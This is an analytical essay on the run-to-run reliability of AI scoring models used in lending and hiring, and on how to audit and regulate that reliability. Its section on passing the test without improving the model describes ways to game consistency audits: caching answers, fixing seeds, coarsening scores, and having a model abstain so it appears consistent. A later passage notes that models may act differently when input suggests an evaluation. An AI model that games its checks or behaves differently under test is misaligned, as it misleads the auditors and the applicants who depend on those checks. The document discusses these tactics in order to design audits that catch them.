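Suppose ten lenders use the same model with a cut score of 70, and an applicant has a true score of 66. Without noise, all ten reject her. With a standard error of 4 points, each lender has a 16% chance of accepting her, and the chance that at least one does is 82%.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this kind of exclusion in real applications. Their data come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, and cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics scores each applicant's game results with a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, and the same results always produce the same score. It reuses an applicant's results for 330 days.

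Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. Pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418 to the fourth power). Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with almost nobody if the decisions had been independent.

Some of this excess would occur with any competent screening, because weaker applicants are more likely to fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and found that rejections were close to independent. But those researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so the applicants hardly differed in quality. The contrast therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from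 sharing a vendor.

Applying to more positions did reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions related to their earlier choices. They needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

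Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people out overall. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Once one firm hires its top candidate, the candidate it ranked second may well be first on the next firm's list. They also argue that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than the combined effect of many.

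Their reply works less well for loans. The number of loans isn't fixed the way the number of vacancies is, and lenders that use the same cutoff score don't move down the list when their best applicants go elsewhere. A shared model could therefore leave more people without credit.

Even so, random noise is a poor remedy for uniform exclusion. It gives more chances to the applicant at 66 but adds no new information about her. A second lender with different criteria might notice something in her favour that the first lender's model always leaves out, while rerunning the first model leaves out the same thing and changes only the random error. Different models, different criteria or a declared lottery are better remedies, and all are compatible with requiring each model to be consistent.

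### How consistent people are

Human judges vary too, often by more than their employers realise. The best-known evidence is in *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases independently, and the auditor measures how much their judgments differ. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurance company in 2015.

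Kahneman measures how much two underwriters disagree by dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2019). If one quotes $725 and the other $1,275, the difference is $550, or 55% of the $1,000 average. That was the median for the company's underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

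Other professions have similar results. Kahneman and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that two analysts at an investment firm differed by 44% on average when they valued the same data. In a study of criminal judges described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists examined 792 suspicious skin lesions and all agreed on only 53.5% of them. That figure exaggerates their disagreement, because unanimity among eight people is hard to achieve. The published vote counts imply that any two of the experts agreed on about 80% of the lesions.

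All these figures compare different people. There is much less evidence about one person judging the same case twice, which is the direct equivalent of a retest. Ashton (2000) reviewed it and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) screened 2,079 papers and found 14 that showed noise in doctors' decisions. Only three of those showed noise that depends on the occasion, such as the effect of fatigue or distraction.

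One study asked surgeons twice whether they would operate in 19 test cases. At least 10% of the answers changed in 17 of the cases, and at least 20% changed in 12 of them. In the study *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, trainees rated the urgency of written emergency cases. Their repeated ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

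For hiring, the evidence comes from a study by Kickresume, a company that sells résumé-writing software. *Recruiters are choosing resumes more randomly than you think*, in Employee Benefit News, reports that six recruiters reviewed thousands of résumés without knowing that some would appear twice. A candidate they had judged a good fit had only a 40% chance of being chosen again, compared with 69% for an applicant passed by the lender's model. But the 40% figure depends heavily on how many candidates a recruiter accepts, and a marketing study of six people is weak evidence about recruiters in general.

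### Human consistency, a fixed level or the best alternative

These results make it hard to demand perfect consistency from a model, but they don't establish that a model as inconsistent as a person is acceptable. A regulator that uses people as the standard also has to decide which human figure to use. Applicants don't choose their underwriter, so they face the differences between underwriters as well as each underwriter's own inconsistency. Replacing the whole department with one model removes the differences between underwriters, so a model as inconsistent as a single underwriter would be clearly more consistent than the department.

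The surgeons and the model also have to be compared on the same cases. The surgeons were divided on the test cases, but more than 95% of them agreed on each of 8 of the 9 control cases. Comparing their reversals on hard cases with a model's flip rate on a typical mix of loan files would make the model look more reliable relative to the surgeons than it is.

A regulator could avoid the comparison with people by setting a fixed limit, such as allowing no more than 5% of decisions to change on a second run. The lender's model would fail with a cut score of 70 but pass with one of 85. Few decisions change at 85 because few applicants are approved, even though those approvals are less stable. Whether a model met a fixed limit on the ICC would likewise depend on the pool of applicants.

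People can become more consistent with help, so the best available alternative to a model is a more demanding standard than ordinary human practice. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, a study of intensive care admissions, median agreement between raters was 49% when physicians set priorities on their own judgment and 64% when a short set of questions determined them. In *Development and Feasibility Study of a Triage Tool for Early Referral*, raters used a structured tool to decide which patients with chronic back and leg pain to refer for a specialist treatment, and their repeated ratings agreed 96% of the time. A clinic considering a language model should compare it with a good checklist, which may cost less.

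The comparison can't be about consistency alone, or a scorecard would always win. If steady errors and run noise are independent, the average squared error of a score is

average squared error = (typical steady error)² + (standard error of measurement)²

where the steady error is the distance between the true score and the correct score. Suppose a scorecard has a typical steady error of 8 points and no noise, while a language model has a steady error of 5 points and a standard error of 4. The scorecard's average squared error is 64 and the model's is 41, so the noisier system is more accurate.

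That still doesn't excuse the noise, which would be much easier to justify if nobody knew how to reduce it. Averaging three runs would lower the model's figure from 41 to about 30. At the price Ayyagari paid, this would add about two cents per file. Longer files and more capable models cost more, but the added cost would still be small compared with what is at stake for the applicant.

### Passing the test without improving the model

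Measuring reliability is cheap. At about one cent per run, ten runs on each of 500 files would cost about $50. But if a vendor's sales depend on the result, it has an incentive to pass in the easiest way, which is to fix the random seed or to store the first answer and reuse it.

A vendor could also raise agreement between runs by making the scores coarser. Two runs of the lender's model give the same whole-number score only about 7% of the time. If the vendor replaced the 0–100 scale with five bands of 20 points each, two runs would agree about 77% of the time without any change to the model. The bands would also hide which applicants were close to the cutoff.

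A vendor could also reduce variation by making the model give nearly everyone the same middling score or refer nearly every file to a person. Workera, which sells skills assessments, describes a résumé scorer that gave both an intern and a principal engineer 25 out of 25 for experience on every run. Its marks for applicants' projects varied widely. A limit on variation alone would allow the useless experience marks and rule out the project marks, which might contain some information.

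A limit on variation therefore has to come with two other tests. One is to reword the files and the prompt without changing their meaning. A system can't pass this test by reusing stored answers, because the text is new, and a fixed seed doesn't ensure that five versions of a file get the same score. The test needn't cost more, because the same 5,000 calls could cover five wordings with two runs each.

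Deployment should also require a test of accuracy. Castleman and colleagues used pairs of résumés in which the stronger one is known. Such pairs would expose a model that gives everyone the same score, because every pair would be a tie. In their study, the median model made 93% of its errors by declining to choose. Auditors should therefore report abstentions separately, so that a vendor can't make a model look consistent by having it refuse to choose.

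These additions weaken the claim that testing takes little time or money. Constructed pairs take little of either, but testing whether a lender's scores predict repayment means waiting to see whether borrowers repay. A regulator can reasonably require repeatability, rewording and simple accuracy tests before deployment, and evidence from real outcomes later.

### Threshold, disclosure or a test of the whole process

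A hard threshold protects applicants even when the buyer doesn't care about consistency. The main difficulty, apart from choosing the number, is deciding what it applies to. An average over many employers can mislead. Across all positions, for example, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for White applicants, above the 80% warning level. But Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of individual positions. A vendor could likewise meet a reliability threshold on average while its model was erratic for particular jobs, so the threshold would have to apply to each employer's own configuration and applicants.

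Requiring disclosure of reliability figures without setting a threshold avoids the need to agree on a number. It would also help buyers, who currently have neither minimum standards nor open test data for assessing a hiring model, as Castleman and colleagues point out. Regulators could learn from the published figures what good systems can achieve, which they need to know before setting any limit.

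But disclosure only works if somebody acts on it. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that when firms learn how inconsistent their own staff's judgments are, "unless there is a lot of energy behind this, nothing happens." Those firms were losing money through the inconsistency, whereas an employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant may never find out, and the applicant can't choose which model reads her résumé. Companies can also easily avoid disclosure rules when they decide for themselves whether the rules apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this has limited the effect of New York City's bias-audit law.

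The third position is to test the whole process, including the human reviewer, because its outcome is what affects the applicant. Suppose an underwriter reviews only the files that the model passes. A file with a true score of 78 passes the model 98% of the time, so two runs disagree only 4% of the time. If the underwriter approves such files 80% of the time, more or less at random, two passes through the full process disagree 34% of the time. Testing only the model would miss nearly all of this inconsistency. It would also miss the benefit of a careful underwriter, who could correct many of the model's errors.

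Testing people takes longer and costs more than testing a model, because people remember files and may be more careful when they know they are being tested. It also can't replace a test of the model, because if the process turns out to be erratic, the lender needs to know whether to fix the model or train the underwriter. Where nobody reviews the files the model rejects, the model needs its own test because its output is the final decision.

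The case for measuring reliability is therefore stronger than the case for setting a single limit on how often decisions may change between runs. Regulators could require every lender, employer or clinic that uses a model for consequential judgments to measure and publish how often its decisions change. Where a person has real discretion, they could require the test to cover the full process, including that person's decision. A hard limit is easiest to defend where the model's rejection is final or a mistake is difficult to undo, and it should reflect what the best practical alternative achieves on the same cases. Elsewhere, an organisation could exceed the usual rate if it explained why it did not average more runs, refer close cases to a person or use a checklist instead.

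## What a reliability audit would measure and report

Published figures on how often decisions change are comparable only if auditors measure them the same way. Without intending to deceive, an auditor could lower the figure by testing easy files, leaving out unreadable outputs or averaging several runs. A lender's audit should therefore start with a written plan that fixes the cases, the runs and the calculations before anyone sees a result.

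### The decision and the configuration

The plan first specifies the decision, which here is whether a file scores at least 70 and goes on to the next stage. It also specifies how many runs the lender uses for a real decision and what happens when an output contains no readable score. If staff may resubmit files, or an underwriter reviews those scoring close to 70, the plan has to cover that too.

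The lender then freezes the configuration and records it. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. For a loan system, the record should also include the software that extracts text from the applicant's documents.

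The audit should record the provider, even when the model's name is the same across providers. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, put 100 simple questions about compass directions to GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through OpenAI and 90 times through Microsoft Azure. The average scores were 84.0% and 83.3%, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). They also note that some services can update a model automatically, and the lender should turn that option off.

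The audit has to use the prompt the lender has deployed, even if a better one exists. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do often adjust the prompt until it performs well, but the lender judges applicants with the deployed prompt. If the lender wants to improve its prompt first, it should do so on other files, because a prompt tuned on the audit's files may do better on them than on new ones.

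### Choosing the cases and what to vary

Suppose the lender draws 300 applications at random from the past few months. About 58 of them will have live scores from 66 to 74, the range that produces more than half of the changed decisions. To study that range more closely, the lender adds 200 applications from it. The live score only determines which applications to add and doesn't count as one of the audit's runs.

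The 200 extra files make the sample unrepresentative, so the auditor has to weight the results. With a standard error of 4 points, two new runs would disagree on about 31% of the files in that range and 6% of the others. Since 19% of applicants fall in the range, the overall disagreement rate is 0.19 × 31% + 0.81 × 6%, or about 11%. Without weighting, the 500 files would give a rate of 19%. The auditor should calculate the ICC from the 300 random files alone, because the extra files narrow the spread of scores.

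What the audit should vary depends on what the lender wants to claim. Repeated runs of the live configuration are enough for a claim of repeatability, but a claim about other reasonable prompt wordings needs a generalizability (G) study with several prompts and at least two runs of each. The lender might also test reformatted files and a backup serving route. Spreading the runs over two weeks, at busy and quiet hours, covers more of the conditions that applicants face.

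An audit should begin with a short trial to check that the software reads every score correctly and that repeated requests produce new responses instead of stored ones. If a second model converts written recommendations into "approve" or "reject", its inconsistency will add to the inconsistency the audit measures. A simple program that reads a score in a fixed format avoids this.

### How many cases and how many runs

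The more files an audit tests, the more precisely it can estimate the disagreement rate for all applicants. Suppose the model judges each file twice. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of finding no disagreements in n independent files is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 299 files, that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Auditors who find no disagreements in 299 files can therefore report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

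The files must be independent, randomly sampled cases, not repeated runs of one file. An audit will usually find some disagreements, which make the estimate less precise. If 33 of 300 files get different decisions on two runs, the disagreement rate is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 15%.

The number of runs matters more for finding individual unstable files. If a file gets its less common verdict with probability q on each run, the chance that k runs include both verdicts is

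1 − (1 − q)ᵏ − qᵏ

The table gives the result for a file that gets its minority verdict 10% of the time.

| Runs of the file | Chance of seeing both verdicts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 29 | 95% |

Advice on the number of runs often concerns average scores, which stabilize in far fewer runs than the result for a single file. Blackwell and colleagues found that at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, three repeats were usually enough to estimate a model's average benchmark score. Three repeats would miss the instability of this file 73% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models with five runs per task. Five runs are reasonable for comparing models but too few to declare a particular file stable.

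To compare audits with different numbers of runs, auditors should use the average chance that two runs disagree. If m of a file's k runs pass, the estimate for that file is

2 × m × (k − m) / (k × (k − 1))

If the model passes a file in eight of ten runs, two runs picked at random from the ten have a 32/90 chance, or about 36%, of disagreeing. The auditor averages this figure over all the files, including those whose result never changed.

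### Calls and cost

The following design would cover the lender's main claims.

| Part of the audit | Design | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Live configuration | 500 files × 10 runs | 5,000 |
| Other prompts | 200 files × 5 prompts × 2 runs | 2,000 |
| Reworded files | 200 files × 2 new versions × 2 runs | 800 |
| Backup serving route | 200 files × 2 runs | 400 |
| Pairs with a known order | 100 pairs × 2 files × 2 runs | 400 |
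| Total | | 8,600 |

At the 0.9 cents per judgment that Ayyagari paid in 2026, this would cost about $77. Using a leading model with extensive reasoning on long files might cost ten times as much per call, or about $770 in total.

Staff time would probably cost more than the runs. Someone has to check that the 400 reworded files still contain the same facts. At ten minutes per file and $60 an hour, that alone comes to $4,000. A lender that wants to save money should therefore reduce the number of files people check before it reduces the number of runs.

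### What the report should contain

The lender's results could fit on one page.

| Item | What the lender would report |
|---|---|
| Runs behind each live decision | 1 |
| Standard error of one run | 4 points, with a separate figure for files near the cut |
| ICC of one run | 0.86, for applicants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 11% for all applicants, 31% for live scores from 66 to 74 |
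| Results by group | The same figures for each group, with the number of files |
| Error against gold labels | The share of known-order pairs in which the weaker file scored higher, with ties counted separately |
| Unreadable outputs | How many there were, and what happens to such files in live use |

Each estimate also needs a confidence interval, and the record of the configuration should accompany the page, with the dates of the runs.

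An audit would report the standard error near the cut separately because precision can vary along the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark that has become too easy for the best models. Its overall reliability can still be high because it separates strong models from weak ones, even though it hardly distinguishes the best models from each other. Similarly, a loan model could give consistent scores to hopeless and flawless applications but erratic scores to those around 70.

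Figures for averaged runs would misrepresent this lender's system, which runs once per applicant. An auditor who ran each file ten times and averaged the results could accurately report an ICC of 0.98 for the averages, and a second set of ten runs would change the decision for only about 3% of applicants. These figures belong in the report only if the lender also averages ten runs in live use. Krzemińska and colleagues point out that averages can still be useful for other purposes, since a measure too unstable to guide the response to one caller may show real patterns across many calls.

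Reporting figures for each group takes more files than reporting only overall figures. If a group has only 50 files and two runs disagree on 11% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 23%. The lender couldn't conclude that the model is as consistent for that group as for others. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many files from the group.

### When to test again

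The lender has to retest on the same files before switching to a new model version, prompt, setting or serving route. It has to count how many decisions change and measure how much the new configuration's scores vary across repeated runs on the same file, since they could vary more even if the average scores stay the same.

If the applicants change, the lender has to retest on a new sample. For example, if it starts advertising to freelancers, the old sample no longer represents the people it judges. A new cut score may not require new runs. If the model returns a score and isn't given the cut score, the auditor can recalculate the disagreement rate from the stored scores, provided that enough files lie near the new cut.

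Unannounced changes require regular monitoring. The lender could keep 200 files as a control set and run them once a week. Blackwell and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, the range in which a future average should fall if nothing has changed:

average of earlier runs ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here n is the number of earlier runs, n′ the number of new ones, s the standard deviation of the earlier runs' averages, and t a constant from Student's t-distribution. With ten earlier runs and a standard error of 4 points per file, s would be about 4/√200, or 0.28, and t would be 2.26. A new weekly average more than about 0.7 points from the earlier average would be a warning.

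With a 95% interval, two or three false alarms a year are normal, so the lender should respond to the first warning by repeating the run. The lender should also compare each file's decision with its usual one, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. A year of weekly runs takes 10,400 calls, or about $93 at Ayyagari's price.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. *Article 15* requires providers to design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

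The article doesn't require anyone to run the same case twice, and it sets no limit on changed decisions. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that it doesn't define "consistent" or explain how to measure it. They suggest that consistent performance could mean low variance over time in a metric such as accuracy.

That reading would leave out most of what a reliability audit measures, because accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions change. Another paragraph of Article 15 may offer a better basis for retesting, since it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that occur within them or their environment. Run-to-run variation arguably fits that description, but the article doesn't mention it.

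The Act comes closer to covering the audit's other items. Nolte and colleagues explain that the required technical documentation must include accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. But an accuracy figure for each group wouldn't show whether the model is less consistent for some groups than for others.

A compliance checklist can leave the same gap. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions about whether a provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes to these without ever having sent the model the same request twice.

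These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the harmonised standards weren't ready. Providers who follow these technical standards are legally presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management. Those still in development could specify repeated runs and a way to calculate disagreement, which would give "consistently" a practical meaning.

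### NIST guidance and medical checklists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several documents on measuring AI, but none requires a reliability audit. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, AI 800-2, with voluntary practices for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. Princeton researchers commented that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, with the variation between runs reported for each task. They argue that developers can find and fix tasks on which a model always fails, but not failures that change from run to run.

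A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), describes a way to measure this by dividing the variance in test results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The averages didn't show that the models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question.

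AI 800-3 also separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider confidence interval, but a lender needs it because future applicants won't be in the audit sample. NIST's examples score answers as right or wrong, but a lender usually doesn't know the right decision on a new application. It could still measure consistency by using the same statistical method with "approved" in place of "correct". AI 800-3 doesn't set an acceptable level of inconsistency.

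NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a third document, a draft framework for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. A lender using the framework could include every test in the table above but would not have to.

The International Network's guidance is more specific about repetition. It recommends several trials per question to measure sampling variation, and warns that outputs can vary even at temperature 0. But it lets the evaluator's budget determine the number of trials. It covers only tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how likely they are to respond in a certain way. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, such as whether an 11% disagreement rate is acceptable for loans.

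Medical researchers have checklists that address randomness more directly. MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park and colleagues published in 2024 for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare, covers how researchers handled randomness, including how often they repeated each query and how they combined the answers. TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues (2025), covers settings such as the temperature and seed. Neither sets a minimum number of runs, so researchers could comply by disclosing that they asked each question once. Lin notes that checklists like these standardise what researchers disclose but don't establish what evidence a claim requires. They also apply only to research papers, so they don't cover a clinic that buys a chatbot without publishing a study of it.

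### Access, withdrawn models and payment

An outside auditor often can't see the configuration. Some hiring tools return only "recommended" or "not recommended", which is enough to measure disagreement but not the standard error. A vendor could supply logs of repeated runs, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the vendor had left some out. It is better for the auditor to submit the files itself, through the same route as real applications, and keep them secret beforehand so that the vendor can't store the answers.

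Test files may also differ from live ones. Removing names and account numbers protects applicants but changes what the model reads. A label such as "test case 17" could also affect the results, since the International Network warns that models may behave differently when the input suggests an evaluation.

The lender can avoid some of these problems by rerunning a random 2% of live files on the day it receives them. With 1,000 applications a week, this would produce 1,040 pairs of runs in a year, enough to estimate a disagreement rate of 11% to within about two percentage points. The lender also needs a rule for files on which the two runs disagree. The obvious one is to send them to an underwriter, because otherwise the lender would knowingly reject people whom its own model had approved.

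Same-day reruns are also useful when a model is later withdrawn. Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash eight weeks after releasing it, so an audit that took two months to commission could have come too late. The stored pairs would still show how consistent the model was while the lender used it, but nobody could test it with a new prompt or rerun a file to check a rejection from that period.

Who should pay for the audit is harder to settle. A vendor that pays may choose a lenient auditor, while a small employer may be unable to afford one. The vendor could pay to test the model and standard prompt, and each customer could test with its own prompt, cut score and applicants. The vendor would then pay once for work that all its customers need, such as checking reworded files. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should test first. Running the model twice on each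 of 299 randomly chosen recent files would be a sensible minimum, and the model calls would cost about $5.
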